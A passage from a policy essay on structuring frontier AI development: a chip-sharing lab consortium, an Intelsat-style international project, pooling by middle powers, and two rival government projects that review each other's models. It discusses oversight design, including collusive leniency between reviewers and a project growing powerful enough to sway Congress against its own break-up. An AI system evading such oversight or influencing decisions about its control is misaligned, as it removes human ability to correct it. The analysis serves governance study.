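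Under the hypothetical allowance, the consortium could use 200,000 of the 320,000 training chips and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Five labs would each get 24,000 of the remaining chips for their own research and for adapting the shared model. The 480,000 chips outside training would run services, and the office could auction that capacity with a limit on each buyer. Customers could still choose among several companies, but every service would use the same underlying model and share its hidden faults.

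The consortium would need rules on price, because members who set the model's wholesale price together could raise it and split the profit, which would recreate the cartel problem. A regulator could require one published, cost-based price for members and outsiders. The members would also have to reveal their training methods to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist, since those methods are much of what their investors are paying for. A lab might keep its best ideas for its own 24,000 chips and contribute mediocre ones to the shared model.

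Forethought has also discussed an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 under American leadership, ran communications satellites. National telephone operators invested in it roughly according to how much they used it, then sold calls to their own customers. An AI version would give companies and allied governments a financial stake and a vote, which might make it easier to join than a weapons project. But the largest user would have the largest vote, as the United States did at first in Intelsat, so allies would have limited influence over how the project used its most powerful models. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores other versions, but it is a work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

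Smaller countries have a simpler reason to pool their chips. Five countries with 20,000 training chips each could together support a frontier project that needs 80,000, which none of them could do alone. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a partnership among middle powers, without the United States or China. An international agreement would have to let countries combine their allowances, much as the EU's members divided a joint climate target among themselves. The United States and China might object because this would add a frontier competitor.

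### Two projects

A government could also support two projects, each with half the training compute. In the example, each would have 160,000 chips, twice what it would need to stay at the frontier. Engineers at one could examine the other's models, and the government would still have a working project if the other failed or had its model stolen. Security would cost more than at one site but less than at five.

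The American nuclear weapons programme, which Aschenbrenner uses to argue for a single chain of command, has for decades combined presidential control of the weapons with competition between laboratories. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each have since reviewed the other's designs.

Two projects would still race each other, and with only two competitors the race could be intense. The compute office could ease it by releasing chips to both on the same dates and barring each project from starting a new training run until the other's reviewers had tested its last model. Those reviewers might be too harsh on a rival, or the two sides might quietly agree to be lenient, so the office would also need its own testers.

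A government could split a merged project into separate labs more easily than it could recreate a lab that had closed. Each new lab could start with a copy of the same model and a fixed share of the allowance. The law that created the project could set a date for the split and require a vote in Congress to postpone it. By that date, though, the project might be powerful enough to influence the vote.
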